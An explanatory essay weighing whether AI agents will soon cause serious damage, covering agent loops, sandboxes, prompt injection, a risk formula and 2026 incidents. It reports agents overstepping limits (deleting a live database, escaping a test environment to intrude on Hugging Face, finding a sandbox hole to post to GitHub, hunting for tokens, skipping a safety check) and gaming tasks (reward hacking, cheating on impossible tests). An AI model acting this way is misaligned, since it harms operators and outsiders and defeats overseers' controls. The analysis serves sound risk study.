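# Are AI agents likely to cause serious real-world damage soon?

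## What agents do and what the dispute is about

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools and chooses its own steps towards a goal someone gives it. A chatbot replies with text, but an agent can also run the code it writes, move files, send email, spend money and log in to other people's computers. Most of this activity is still software work. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, catalogued 177,436 publicly available agent tools. Tools for software work made up 67% of them and about 90% of downloads.

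Agents have already done damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a business founder's live database in July 2025. A year later, an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) cites this intrusion as a case of an agent departing from its assigned task. Some people see such events as early signs of much worse damage within a few years. Others think they are familiar kinds of software faults, which engineers will fix as they have fixed earlier ones.

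### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's machine sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

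The model only produces text, and the program around it turns some of that text into action. A check can go between the text and the action.

*How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide to building on its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a developer asking the agent to fix the failing tests in a file of login code. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It then reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it sends a one-line report to the developer, who never specified any of these steps. A larger job, such as restructuring the login code, can take dozens of tool calls.

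The program can ask a person for approval before it carries out the model's request. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a default under which Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed anything or ran most commands. In the login example, it would ask the developer before running the tests and again before making the edit. If the developer refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of its call, and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot go on. Other settings require fewer approvals. One approves all file edits automatically, another lets a second model, called a classifier, decide, and the loosest runs nearly everything without asking, which Anthropic recommends only in isolated environments. The programmer Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier would become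 the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026. On those plans, a person no longer approves most steps unless they change the setting.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. It matters even when an agent is only running tests, because a test suite is itself code and can start other programs. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write inside the project folder but not outside it, and lets them reach the internet only through a program with a list of approved addresses. Anthropic argues that each restriction needs the other. An agent with open network access could send out secret keys found on the disk, and an agent with unrestricted disk access could alter the files that enforce the sandbox. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the command line that Codex itself supplies, and that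 tools a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let software act in someone's name. Suppose the developer now wants the repaired file sent to the team's shared code store on GitHub, which requires a token. If the token is on the machine where the agent works, a command the agent runs may be able to read it and use it for whatever else the token permits. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code avoids this by keeping the real token outside the sandbox. The agent holds a limited credential, and a separate program checks that the code is going to the agreed place before it attaches the real token.

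Everything the agent reads and does accumulates in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work from at once. When the window fills, the program replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may not be kept. A rule meant to prevent damage, such as "leave the customer records alone", can be lost this way if it was typed at the start of a long job. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a file that the program reloads with every request.

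### Basic terms

*Tool access* (also called actuator access) is what an operator gives an agent to act with, such as a command line, credentials, email, payments or devices. An agent that can only read a database may report a wrong figure, but it cannot delete the database. Stein separates tools that read data, tools that analyse it and tools that change something in the world. He also separates narrow tools, such as one that sends a cryptocurrency payment, from general ones, such as control of a whole browser. An agent can do the most with general tools that change things in the world.

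*Autonomy* is how much an agent does without a person approving or checking each step. The same agent can have little autonomy when a developer approves each command, and a great deal when it works overnight and reports in the morning. Whoever sets up the agent chooses how much autonomy it has, so the same model can fail differently on the same task under different settings, as Wang and colleagues point out.

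*Capability* is what an agent can do, and *propensity* is what it tends to do when left to choose. A model might be able to find a stray password and log in with it, but nearly always stop and ask for permission. The two call for different controls. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that training and instructions shape only what an agent tends to do, while a sandbox or a missing credential limits what it can reach.

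*Misalignment* means that a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent whose job is to keep customers from cancelling. It discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and ends up harassing people. The word has a wide and a narrow sense, which causes a good deal of misunderstanding. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses the wide sense. It defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities "in ways that conflict with human intentions, values, or norms". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the narrow sense, in which a misaligned model is, in the standard case, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic's engineers wrote there in March 2026 that they did not see this in practice. Yet the same article lists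 agents that did things their users would not have approved, and a persistent tendency to do so is also misalignment under the wide definition.

*Reward hacking* means getting the score or reward for a task in a way its designers did not intend. Claude models, for example, have looked through a project's version history to find the answers to a coding test. The term applies even when the behavior breaks nothing, which is often the case.

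### Four routes to damage

The simplest way an agent can cause damage is by making a mistake. Suppose a user tells an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster, and the agent tries to delete the job with the closest name, which might belong to a colleague. Anthropic adapted this example from its own log of incidents, and describes the general pattern as an agent misjudging how much its action will affect. The people who set up an agent can also be at fault. For example, a badly configured price-monitoring agent may overwhelm another company's service with requests.

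An agent can also knowingly exceed its authority to finish a task. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent met a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In a third, a safety check blocked a software release, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. "Knowingly" here means that the limit or refusal was in the text the model was working from, and need not imply anything about a mind. An *unsanctioned action* is one outside what the operator authorised, whether or not it does any harm. The line between knowingly exceeding authority and making an error is not sharp. When someone asks an agent to clean up "old branches" of a code project and it starts deleting the shared copies, it may have misread the request or knowingly gone beyond it.

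In a hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent will read as part of its job, and the model follows them as though they came from its user. This is usually called prompt injection, and it works because the model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. An outsider can also attack the program around the model by conventional means.

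Finally, a user may direct an agent to do harm. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a romance-scam agent that talks with hundreds of victims, each of whom sees only the invented suitor. Such an agent may be doing exactly what its user wants, so making it more reliable would increase the harm.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Better judgement about what a command will do helps prevent errors but does little to stop a swindler with a paid account. But sources classify cases differently. Anthropic groups careless users with malicious ones, though a careless instruction fits better under error because nobody meant harm. Chocron and colleagues sort by the intent of whoever deployed the agent, so they count a hijacked agent as unintentional even though the hijacker acted deliberately. Counts from different sources therefore cannot simply be added together. Victims cannot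 always tell the routes to harm apart either. The owner of an attacked server has a record of the requests but no direct way to learn which account was behind them or why.

### What counts as serious, and how soon

Damage from agents runs from the trivial to the disastrous, and a rough scale helps to keep the cases apart.

| Level | Who suffers, and how badly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | One user, who can recover | An agent deletes a file, and a backup restores it |
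| Moderate | A team or a set of customers, for hours or days | A shared service goes down for an afternoon |
| Major | An organisation that loses something it cannot readily replace, or people who suffer lasting harm | A firm loses its customer records for good, or thieves empty its accounts |
| Mass | Large numbers of people, or an economy | A cyberattack cuts off a region's power and people die |

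"Serious" damage means damage rated major or mass on the scale, and a single death counts as major. The scale applies to *realised harm*, which is harm that a real person or organisation suffered. A *near miss* is an event that could have done serious harm but was stopped or happened to do little. "Near-term" means within one to three years of December 2026, so by the end of 2029 at the latest.

How likely serious damage is to happen somewhere depends as much on *exposure*, the amount of agent activity in which a failure could occur, as on how often agents fail. If, hypothetically, one task in ten million ended in a major loss, a user might never see one, but a billion tasks would produce about a hundred.

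California has set a legal threshold near the top of the scale. Its Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the bill's text, which defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Public.Law's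 *Labor Code section 1107* defines the term in nearly the same words but refers to a "foundation model", a broader class with no computing threshold.

Both halves of that definition exclude a lot. An agent that mistakenly wiped out a bank's records, using access the bank had given it, would arguably be doing none of the three things, however large the loss. Losses of $2 million at each of a thousand separate firms would not count as a single incident. The duty to report is somewhat wider. Developers must notify the state within 15 days of a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. Still, an agent could destroy a company's whole database without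 the developer having to report it, so the statute is useful for identifying mass harm but too narrow to define "serious" damage.

### The two views

People who hold the *growing-risk view* think serious damage from agents is a near-term concern because agents are gaining capability, autonomy and access. They expect agents to make fewer blunders as models improve, but also to find more ways around obstacles and have more power over important systems. Anthropic's engineers report that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing. Stein likewise expects wider autonomy and tool access to amplify misuse, mistakes and misalignment.

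The *quality-control view* holds that current failures are mainly errors of reliability, configuration and permissions that ordinary engineering can fix, such as giving an agent a password it did not need or failing to test a backup. This view is often based on a broader outlook on AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, as a technology that may transform society but is not like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, and favour a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part. They take the risks seriously and do not see them only as bugs.

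A person can hold both views about different routes to damage. Someone might expect engineers to bring accidental deletions under control, as they did with earlier kinds of software fault, and still fear what criminals will do with a capable agent. Someone else might trust the police and the security industry to handle criminals, but worry more about agents that go beyond their instructions in order to finish a job.

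## The argument that capability, autonomy and access raise the risk

The argument that risk is growing rests on five premises. Agents take more actions that matter. People check fewer of those actions, and each one can have wider effects. More skilled agents can cause harm in ways that weaker ones could not. Agents' tendency to make mistakes or exceed their authority does not fall fast enough to offset these changes. If all five premises are true, total damage grows even if each new model behaves better than the last.

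*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users give up control. The paper sorts AI systems into five levels, from a model whose output a program simply prints to one that writes and runs new code, and asks how each step up affects 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. It concludes that developers should stop at "semi-autonomous" agents, over which people keep some control. Supporters of full autonomy hope it could offset human irrationality, or lead to AI that helps with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over an AI with general, human-level abilities.

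Their argument is conceptual. They reviewed research and product descriptions but did not measure whether failures increase with autonomy. They also leave it unclear which agents they would rule out. They define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent in a secure sandbox would not count as fully autonomous. But their table of autonomy levels gives the top level to any model that creates and runs new code, which ordinary coding agents already do.

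*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from hundreds of online reports of AI systems that appeared to defy or deceive their users. It argues that the harm from such behavior depends on what people entrust to agents as well as on how agents tend to behave. The paper therefore predicts more damage as agents gain access to infrastructure and money, even if their tendencies stay the same: "equivalent propensities will produce substantially more severe consequences".

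Some developers say much the same about their own products. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) calls Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model the company had released up to then, yet rates its overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was more capable than its predecessors, and people let it act with more autonomy.

### The expected loss

A short formula shows how the premises combine:

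H = N × p × s × L

H is the expected loss over a period such as a year, and N is the number of consequential actions agents take in that period. For each action, p is the chance that it goes harmfully wrong, s is the chance that safeguards miss a harmful action, and L is the average loss when safeguards miss one. Anthropic divides its own estimate similarly, judging separately how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite the safeguards.

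Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents take a million consequential actions a year and one in 10,000 goes harmfully wrong. Safeguards miss a tenth of these 100 failures, and each of the ten they miss does $10,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $100,000. Now suppose the number of actions grows 20-fold and the loss per failure grows 10-fold. If nothing else changes, the expected loss rises to $20 million. To keep it at $100,000, the chance that an action goes wrong and gets past the safeguards (p × s) has to fall 200-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20 million. Developers could achieve this by cutting the rate of harmful failures 20-fold and the share that safeguards miss 10-fold. Even then, the expected damage would come from one loss of $100,000 instead of ten losses of $10,000.

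A single change can also affect more than one term. A more skilled agent may make fewer errors, which lowers p, but it may also get better at evading controls, which raises s.

### More actions and fewer checks

The premise that agents are taking more consequential actions is the easiest to defend. Tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of agent-tool use in the 16 months to February 2026, according to Stein's estimate from download figures. But most of these tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files, and many organisations are wary of going further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names doubts about agents' reliability, security and trustworthiness as a barrier to adoption. This caution could keep agents away from the most dangerous work until they are fit for it.

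But the barrier weakens as agents improve, and it may not last long. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could also drain it. A year later, Stein found that the use of agents for financial transactions, which is potentially high-stakes, was growing fast.

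Bengio and colleagues warn that when agents act autonomously, people find it harder to step in before a failure causes harm. Mitchell and colleagues point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the mistake was discovered only because people compared different warning systems. The case shows the value of a second, independent check, though the faulty computers were not agents and made no decisions.

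Automatic reviewers can check every action an agent takes, while a tired developer who approves every request provides little protection. OpenAI ran such a reviewer on some of the agent runs behind the Hugging Face intrusion and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. So s could fall even as people approve fewer steps. But OpenAI ran this test after the intrusion, and a reviewer helps only if someone has switched it on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) examines three sets of incidents from that summer, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models acted against real systems during tests. In all three, some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

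### Wider reach and greater skill

Most of the harms that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found were minor or easy to reverse. They attribute this to the kind of work agents mostly do, since a backup or version history can often restore code or data that an agent ruins. They expect worse harms as agents move into financial systems, national infrastructure and physical processes.

Operators choose how much access to give an agent, however, which is a good reason not to treat rising losses as inevitable. A $50 spending limit, for example, caps the loss from an agent's purchases no matter how badly the model behaves. But limiting access to make an agent less dangerous often makes it less useful too. Stein found that general tools, such as control of a whole browser, drove much of the growth in tools that change things.

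Access to tools may also affect how a model behaves. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) set up a simulated bank that allowed at most $1,000 per transfer and forbade splitting a larger sum. When the model Llama 3.1 could only answer in text, it never advised breaking these rules. When it could also make transfers, it broke or tried to break them in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was framed. In one example, it refused in text to send $2,000, but with the tool it sent two payments of $1,000. The models in this study are far weaker than today's, so the rates are poor evidence about current agents. Still, the results show that a model's answers in conversation can be a poor predictor of what it will do with tools.

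A more capable model can get past limits that stopped earlier ones. According to OpenAI's account of a weakness in one of its sandboxes, cited by the Institute for Security and Technology, earlier models had run into the same obstacle and given up. In a related case, a newer model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post its results publicly on GitHub, although its instructions were to post them only to Slack. Earlier models may have behaved well partly because they were unable to do otherwise. In a passage quoted in the Institute's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic compares the situation to mountaineering, where a careful, experienced guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because the novice cannot get them up the most dangerous mountains.

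Defenders can also use capable models to find weaknesses first, as OpenAI did with its own research systems after the intrusion. But they have to keep searching because systems change constantly, and OpenAI warns that a group of agents may find the one misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect setup. Better agents can also finish more of their tasks by permitted means, so they have less reason to break the rules. However, people may respond by giving them harder tasks, and agents would then still face some that they cannot finish within the rules.

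### Why an impossible task pushes an agent towards forbidden routes

Suppose a task has no permitted solution, perhaps because a file is missing or a test contains a mistake. As the agent tries permitted approaches and they fail, more and more of the options left are forbidden. A capable agent can keep trying after a weak one would have run out of ideas and stopped, and it is more likely to make a forbidden option succeed.

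Bouke (2026) models this mathematically in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*. Each attempt can end the run in one of four ways: the agent finishes the task within the rules, it stops and reports the problem, a monitor halts it, or it "escapes", meaning that an unsanctioned action takes effect. Otherwise the agent tries again. If the chances stay the same across attempts, the share of runs that eventually escape is the chance of escape on each attempt divided by the sum of all four chances.

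In an invented example, an unmonitored agent has a 20% chance of finishing on each attempt, a 4% chance of stopping and a 1% chance of escaping. Eventually, 1 run in 25 escapes. If the task is impossible, the agent can't finish, and 1 run in 5 escapes. If the agent is also more persistent and stops on only 1 attempt in 1,000, about 61% of runs escape within 100 attempts, up from 20%, although the agent is no more likely to break a rule on any single attempt. Real chances will change during a run, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

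Training can strengthen an agent's habit of completing tasks by unintended means. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time through an interface that couldn't set one. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had full administrator rights, and used them to change the time. In another task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where it was stored and copied it. The agent earned a reward for this, which made similar behavior more likely. OpenAI says its training runs are so large that it cannot easily ensure every problem can be solved in the intended way. In the Hugging Face case, according to Redwood Research, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake.

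Yet agents often behave well on impossible tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 routine jobs such as coding invoices and processing refunds. The goal was to complete every item in a queue, but one item could not be completed within the rules. The agent had a forbidden tool that would have completed it, and neither version used that tool in 840 runs.

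This is encouraging, but the rules made compliance easier by telling the agent to set the blocked item aside. The test was also too small to rule out rare failures. Even if all 840 runs are treated as alike, a true violation rate of about 1 in 280 could have produced no violations, and agents in the invented example above go wrong on only 1 action in 10,000.

Agents seem much less likely to cheat when they have a proper way to get out of a task. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one group of tasks, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for a person to look at. Monitors that can halt a run and limits on the number of attempts should also help. These are ordinary engineering measures, but they have to work. Bouke also describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6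 that tried to abandon a task. The command failed because of a misconfiguration, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

### Whether agents' conduct improves fast enough

The main objection to the argument that risk is growing is that better models make fewer mistakes and follow instructions more closely. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 takes substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and is much less likely to fail to mention flawed code. The software and instructions around a model can make an even bigger difference. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI measured its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test, and found that it can fall more than 100-fold when a model runs with the software and standing instructions used for ChatGPT.

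A 100-fold gain would cover much of the 200-fold cut in the hypothetical example. But an operator gets that gain only once, and someone who runs the model in a different setup may not get it at all. Offsetting growth that continues year after year requires continued improvement.

Agents also need to still have their instructions in order to follow them. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on simulated office and technical work in which a safe way to do the job was always available. In some runs, the software summarised the agent's earlier work and left out the rules about what it must not do. When this happened and a forbidden action was possible, agents took that action in 55% of runs in the main study and 62% across ten further kinds of work. Restoring the original rules reduced the 62% to zero. In the main study, however, agents that could see the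 rules still took the forbidden action about 9% of the time, according to Bouke's breakdown.

Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. The failure has a clear cause, and the remedy is simply to keep the rules in every summary. But agents with more autonomy do longer jobs, which need more summaries, so there are more chances to lose a rule.

Anthropic's judgement that Mythos Preview behaved better but was still riskier is the most direct support for the claim that conduct is not improving fast enough. The judgement covers only the risk that a model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, so it leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. It is also an expert assessment without a measured failure rate behind it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cannot supply that rate either, because they do not know how many interactions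 went well. They add that the worst cases they found, such as deleted databases, may have come from poor understanding of instructions. If so, such cases might become rarer as models become more capable.

### What the average hides

H is an average, and two situations with the same H can play out very differently, partly because agents act quickly. A person who needs ten minutes to notice a problem can stop a slow worker after one bad action, but an agent may have taken dozens by then. During the July 2026 intrusion, agents took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute. Estimates of s that treat each action separately don't account for this, because one undetected failure can lead to many more before anyone reacts.

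Some actions cannot be undone. Restoring a database may take its owner an afternoon, but nobody can recall a cryptocurrency payment or make a leaked medical record private again. Averaging reversible and irreversible losses gives a moderate figure that describes neither.

Copies of the same model can also fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 firms has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $1 million to a faulty agent. The expected total loss is $1 million a year, whether or not the failures are connected. If they are independent, at least one firm loses money in about 63% of years, and ten losses in the same year would be extremely rare. If instead every loss comes from a fault in a model that all the firms use, they lose nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $1 billion in the remaining year. A long period without losses is therefore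 much weaker evidence of safety when failures are connected.

Insurers worry in particular about many losses with a common cause. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's agent, but not a single fault that causes a thousand losses at once. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a scenario from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The figure is not a forecast, and the company sells insurance for AI agents, so it gains if others take the danger seriously. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US Congress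 prepare a federal backstop for connected losses too large for private insurers.

Firms give copies of the same model different tools, instructions and permissions, which should limit how often the copies fail together. OpenAI's 100-fold difference suggests how much such things can matter. A fault in the model itself could still affect many of these setups at once, and Stein warns that a single bad update to a widely used model could cause failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. He describes the broader dangers of many agents acting together, such as automated withdrawals that set off a bank run, as mostly theoretical so far.

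## The quality-control view, and what would tell the two views apart

Someone who holds the quality-control view can accept the formula for expected loss and still expect losses to stay small. Engineers can make harmful actions rarer, catch more of them and limit the damage each one does. Operators decide how much consequential work to give agents, and they can give them less after a bad experience.

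### Ordinary causes and ordinary fixes

On this view, any system administrator would recognise the causes of most agent failures. An agent has permission to delete a database that it only needs to read. Several people and agents share one password, so nobody can limit or trace what each of them does. A backup is missing or untested. A task contains a mistake that makes it impossible. A model gets a job right 19 times out of 20, and its operator relies on it as if it never failed.

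Engineers know how to deal with each of these. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow remedies from older fields in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Cybersecurity supplies "least privilege", the rule that a person or program gets only the access its job requires. Safety engineering supplies fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it passes a preset limit. Interface designers have learned to make changes reversible. A company could apply all of these to an agent that handles refunds, setting limits that hold however badly the model behaves. Its credential would only let it issue refunds, a circuit breaker would stop it after it paid out $5,000 in an hour, and each payment would wait a day so that a person could cancel it.

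Narayanan and Kapoor prefer auditing agents before they go into service, and monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, to having a person approve every action. They expect such approval to become a formality, or to lose out to a cheaper and less safe alternative. They also doubt that training a model to refuse harmful requests can stop deliberate misuse, because nothing available to the model shows whether a persuasive email is for marketing or for fraud. They therefore think the main defences belong downstream of the model, such as in email filters, browsers and operating systems.

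### Losses and slow adoption as brakes

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect incentives to make developers test agents in stages before anyone trusts them with consequential decisions. They compare this to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers had to show that the cars were safe on a small scale before trying a larger one, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do.

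Careless firms may also lose business. Cruise, a self-driving company with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause both failures.

Kapoor and colleagues give another reason to expect slow adoption in difficult work. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected leading agents' papers. If managing a hospital is more like open-ended research than like passing a software test, hospital managers have good reason to wait before adopting AI. The gap is little reassurance about hacking, because an agent can easily check whether it has broken into a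 computer.

Market pressure also works poorly when the firm that causes a loss does not pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many industries, from mining to meatpacking, neglected safety until regulators made them bear the cost. They add that market forces arguably failed with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Harm from agents may be easy or hard to trace. A firm whose agent deletes the firm's own database knows what happened and pays for it, but a stranger whose server an agent attacks may never learn whose agent it was.

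Criminals can also adopt AI faster than hospitals and banks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt a technology. They propose better defences for schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies, which governments have been slow to fund. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further, disputing both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that controls are enough without alignment.

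### How the incidents of 2026 fit the view

In the summer of 2026, agents in tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute acted against real outside systems. Several commentators blamed the people who had set up the tests. Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that the British agents attacked real targets, because the institute had deliberately given them open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that years-old security standards would have prevented the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Willison also quotes an executive at the cloud company Modal, who said that the agent in the Hugging Face case had used a service that a customer had left open to anyone on the internet.

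In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree that these incidents are mainly security failures and that known controls would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. But they say 30-year-old security methods are not enough. They argue that more capable agents will need better controls, and that companies will need tools and internal rules to put those controls into use. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. They admit that in 2025 they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions".

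That admission weakens the quality-control view more than any technical detail of the incidents does. The view holds only if a fix exists and someone applies it in time. The incidents suggest that fixes exist but that people may not apply them in time, even at organisations that know more about agents than almost any of their customers do.

OpenAI does not blame the setup alone. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes ordinary security work (network limits, confinement and better monitoring) and changes to how OpenAI trains its models.

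*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, argues instead that a language model continues a course of action it has begun and cannot step back to ask whether the plan still makes sense. On this account, the Hugging Face intrusion shows that the models' intelligence is limited, not that they have a will of their own. The argument is philosophical, and its claim about what models cannot do is open to dispute. But even if it is right, the fault lies in the model, so narrow permissions and good backups would contain the damage without correcting the fault.

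### Why a quality-control problem can still be serious

The weakest step in the quality-control argument is the inference that a quality-control problem is not serious, since ordinary software faults have ruined companies.

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in its software. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, Knight had left an unused function in the system that sent its orders to the stock market. In late July it installed new code incorrectly, and when the market opened, some orders triggered the old function, which did not detect when an order had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the system sent out more than 4 million in 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others, according to the SEC's order against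 the firm. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Every cause was mundane. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* reports the regulator's finding that Knight lacked adequate controls to stop orders that exceeded preset financial limits. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's summary of the case, describes how Knight's system detected an error and sent staff 97 automated emails before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

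In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. The update did more damage than most cyberattacks. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

Another run of failures occurred within five days in November 2026. A fault at Microsoft disrupted email and other services in 74 countries, a flood of data on an air traffic network halted departing flights across the United States, and a bug interrupted services at JPMorgan Chase, according to the Hindustan Times' *Lessons on security from Microsoft, FAA, JPMorgan outages*. More than 1.5 million passengers were due to fly on the evening of the halt. In *We Get the Infrastructure We Pay For*, the security expert Schneier (2026) attributes that week's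 failures to coincidence and fragile infrastructure. As far as he knows, neither attackers nor AI caused them.

The Hindustan Times concludes that a fault does damage in proportion to how much depends on the system it hits. An ordinary mistake in an important system can therefore do more damage than a clever escape from a test environment. Knight's software had no way to notice that 4 million orders was an absurd response to 212. An agent might notice such an error, but it could also do more damage than Knight's software, because an agent that runs into a limit can look for a way round it.

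Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In their 2025 essay they write that an agent in control of almost every consumer device might cause "catastrophically widespread data loss", though they consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident. A supporter of the quality-control view could also fall back on the more modest claim that agents will cause serious losses from time to time, as other software does, and that society will absorb them. This is a reasonable position, but anyone who holds it accepts that serious damage is likely and disputes only whether it will keep growing.

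Known fixes also take skilled people's time, which is scarce. *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (Observer, 2026) reports that Microsoft's security release for November 2026 fixed 1,235 flaws, up from 63 a year earlier, as AI tools found far more of them. Installing a fix in a hurry may break a company's systems, but testing it carefully first leaves the flaw open for longer. The article's writer, who works with technology executives, suspects that this pressure contributed to some of the November outages but cannot show that it did.

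### Six tests

Both views can explain almost any single incident after the fact. They differ more clearly in what they predict about patterns over time.

| What to measure | If the quality-control view is right | If the growing-risk view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per run in successive models with the same access | It falls steeply | It falls slowly, or errors fall while unsanctioned actions do not |
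| How agents come to cross limits | They mostly misread the limit or lose track of it | They increasingly recognise the limit and cross it anyway |
| What happens after a fix | That class of failure ends | The failure returns by another route |
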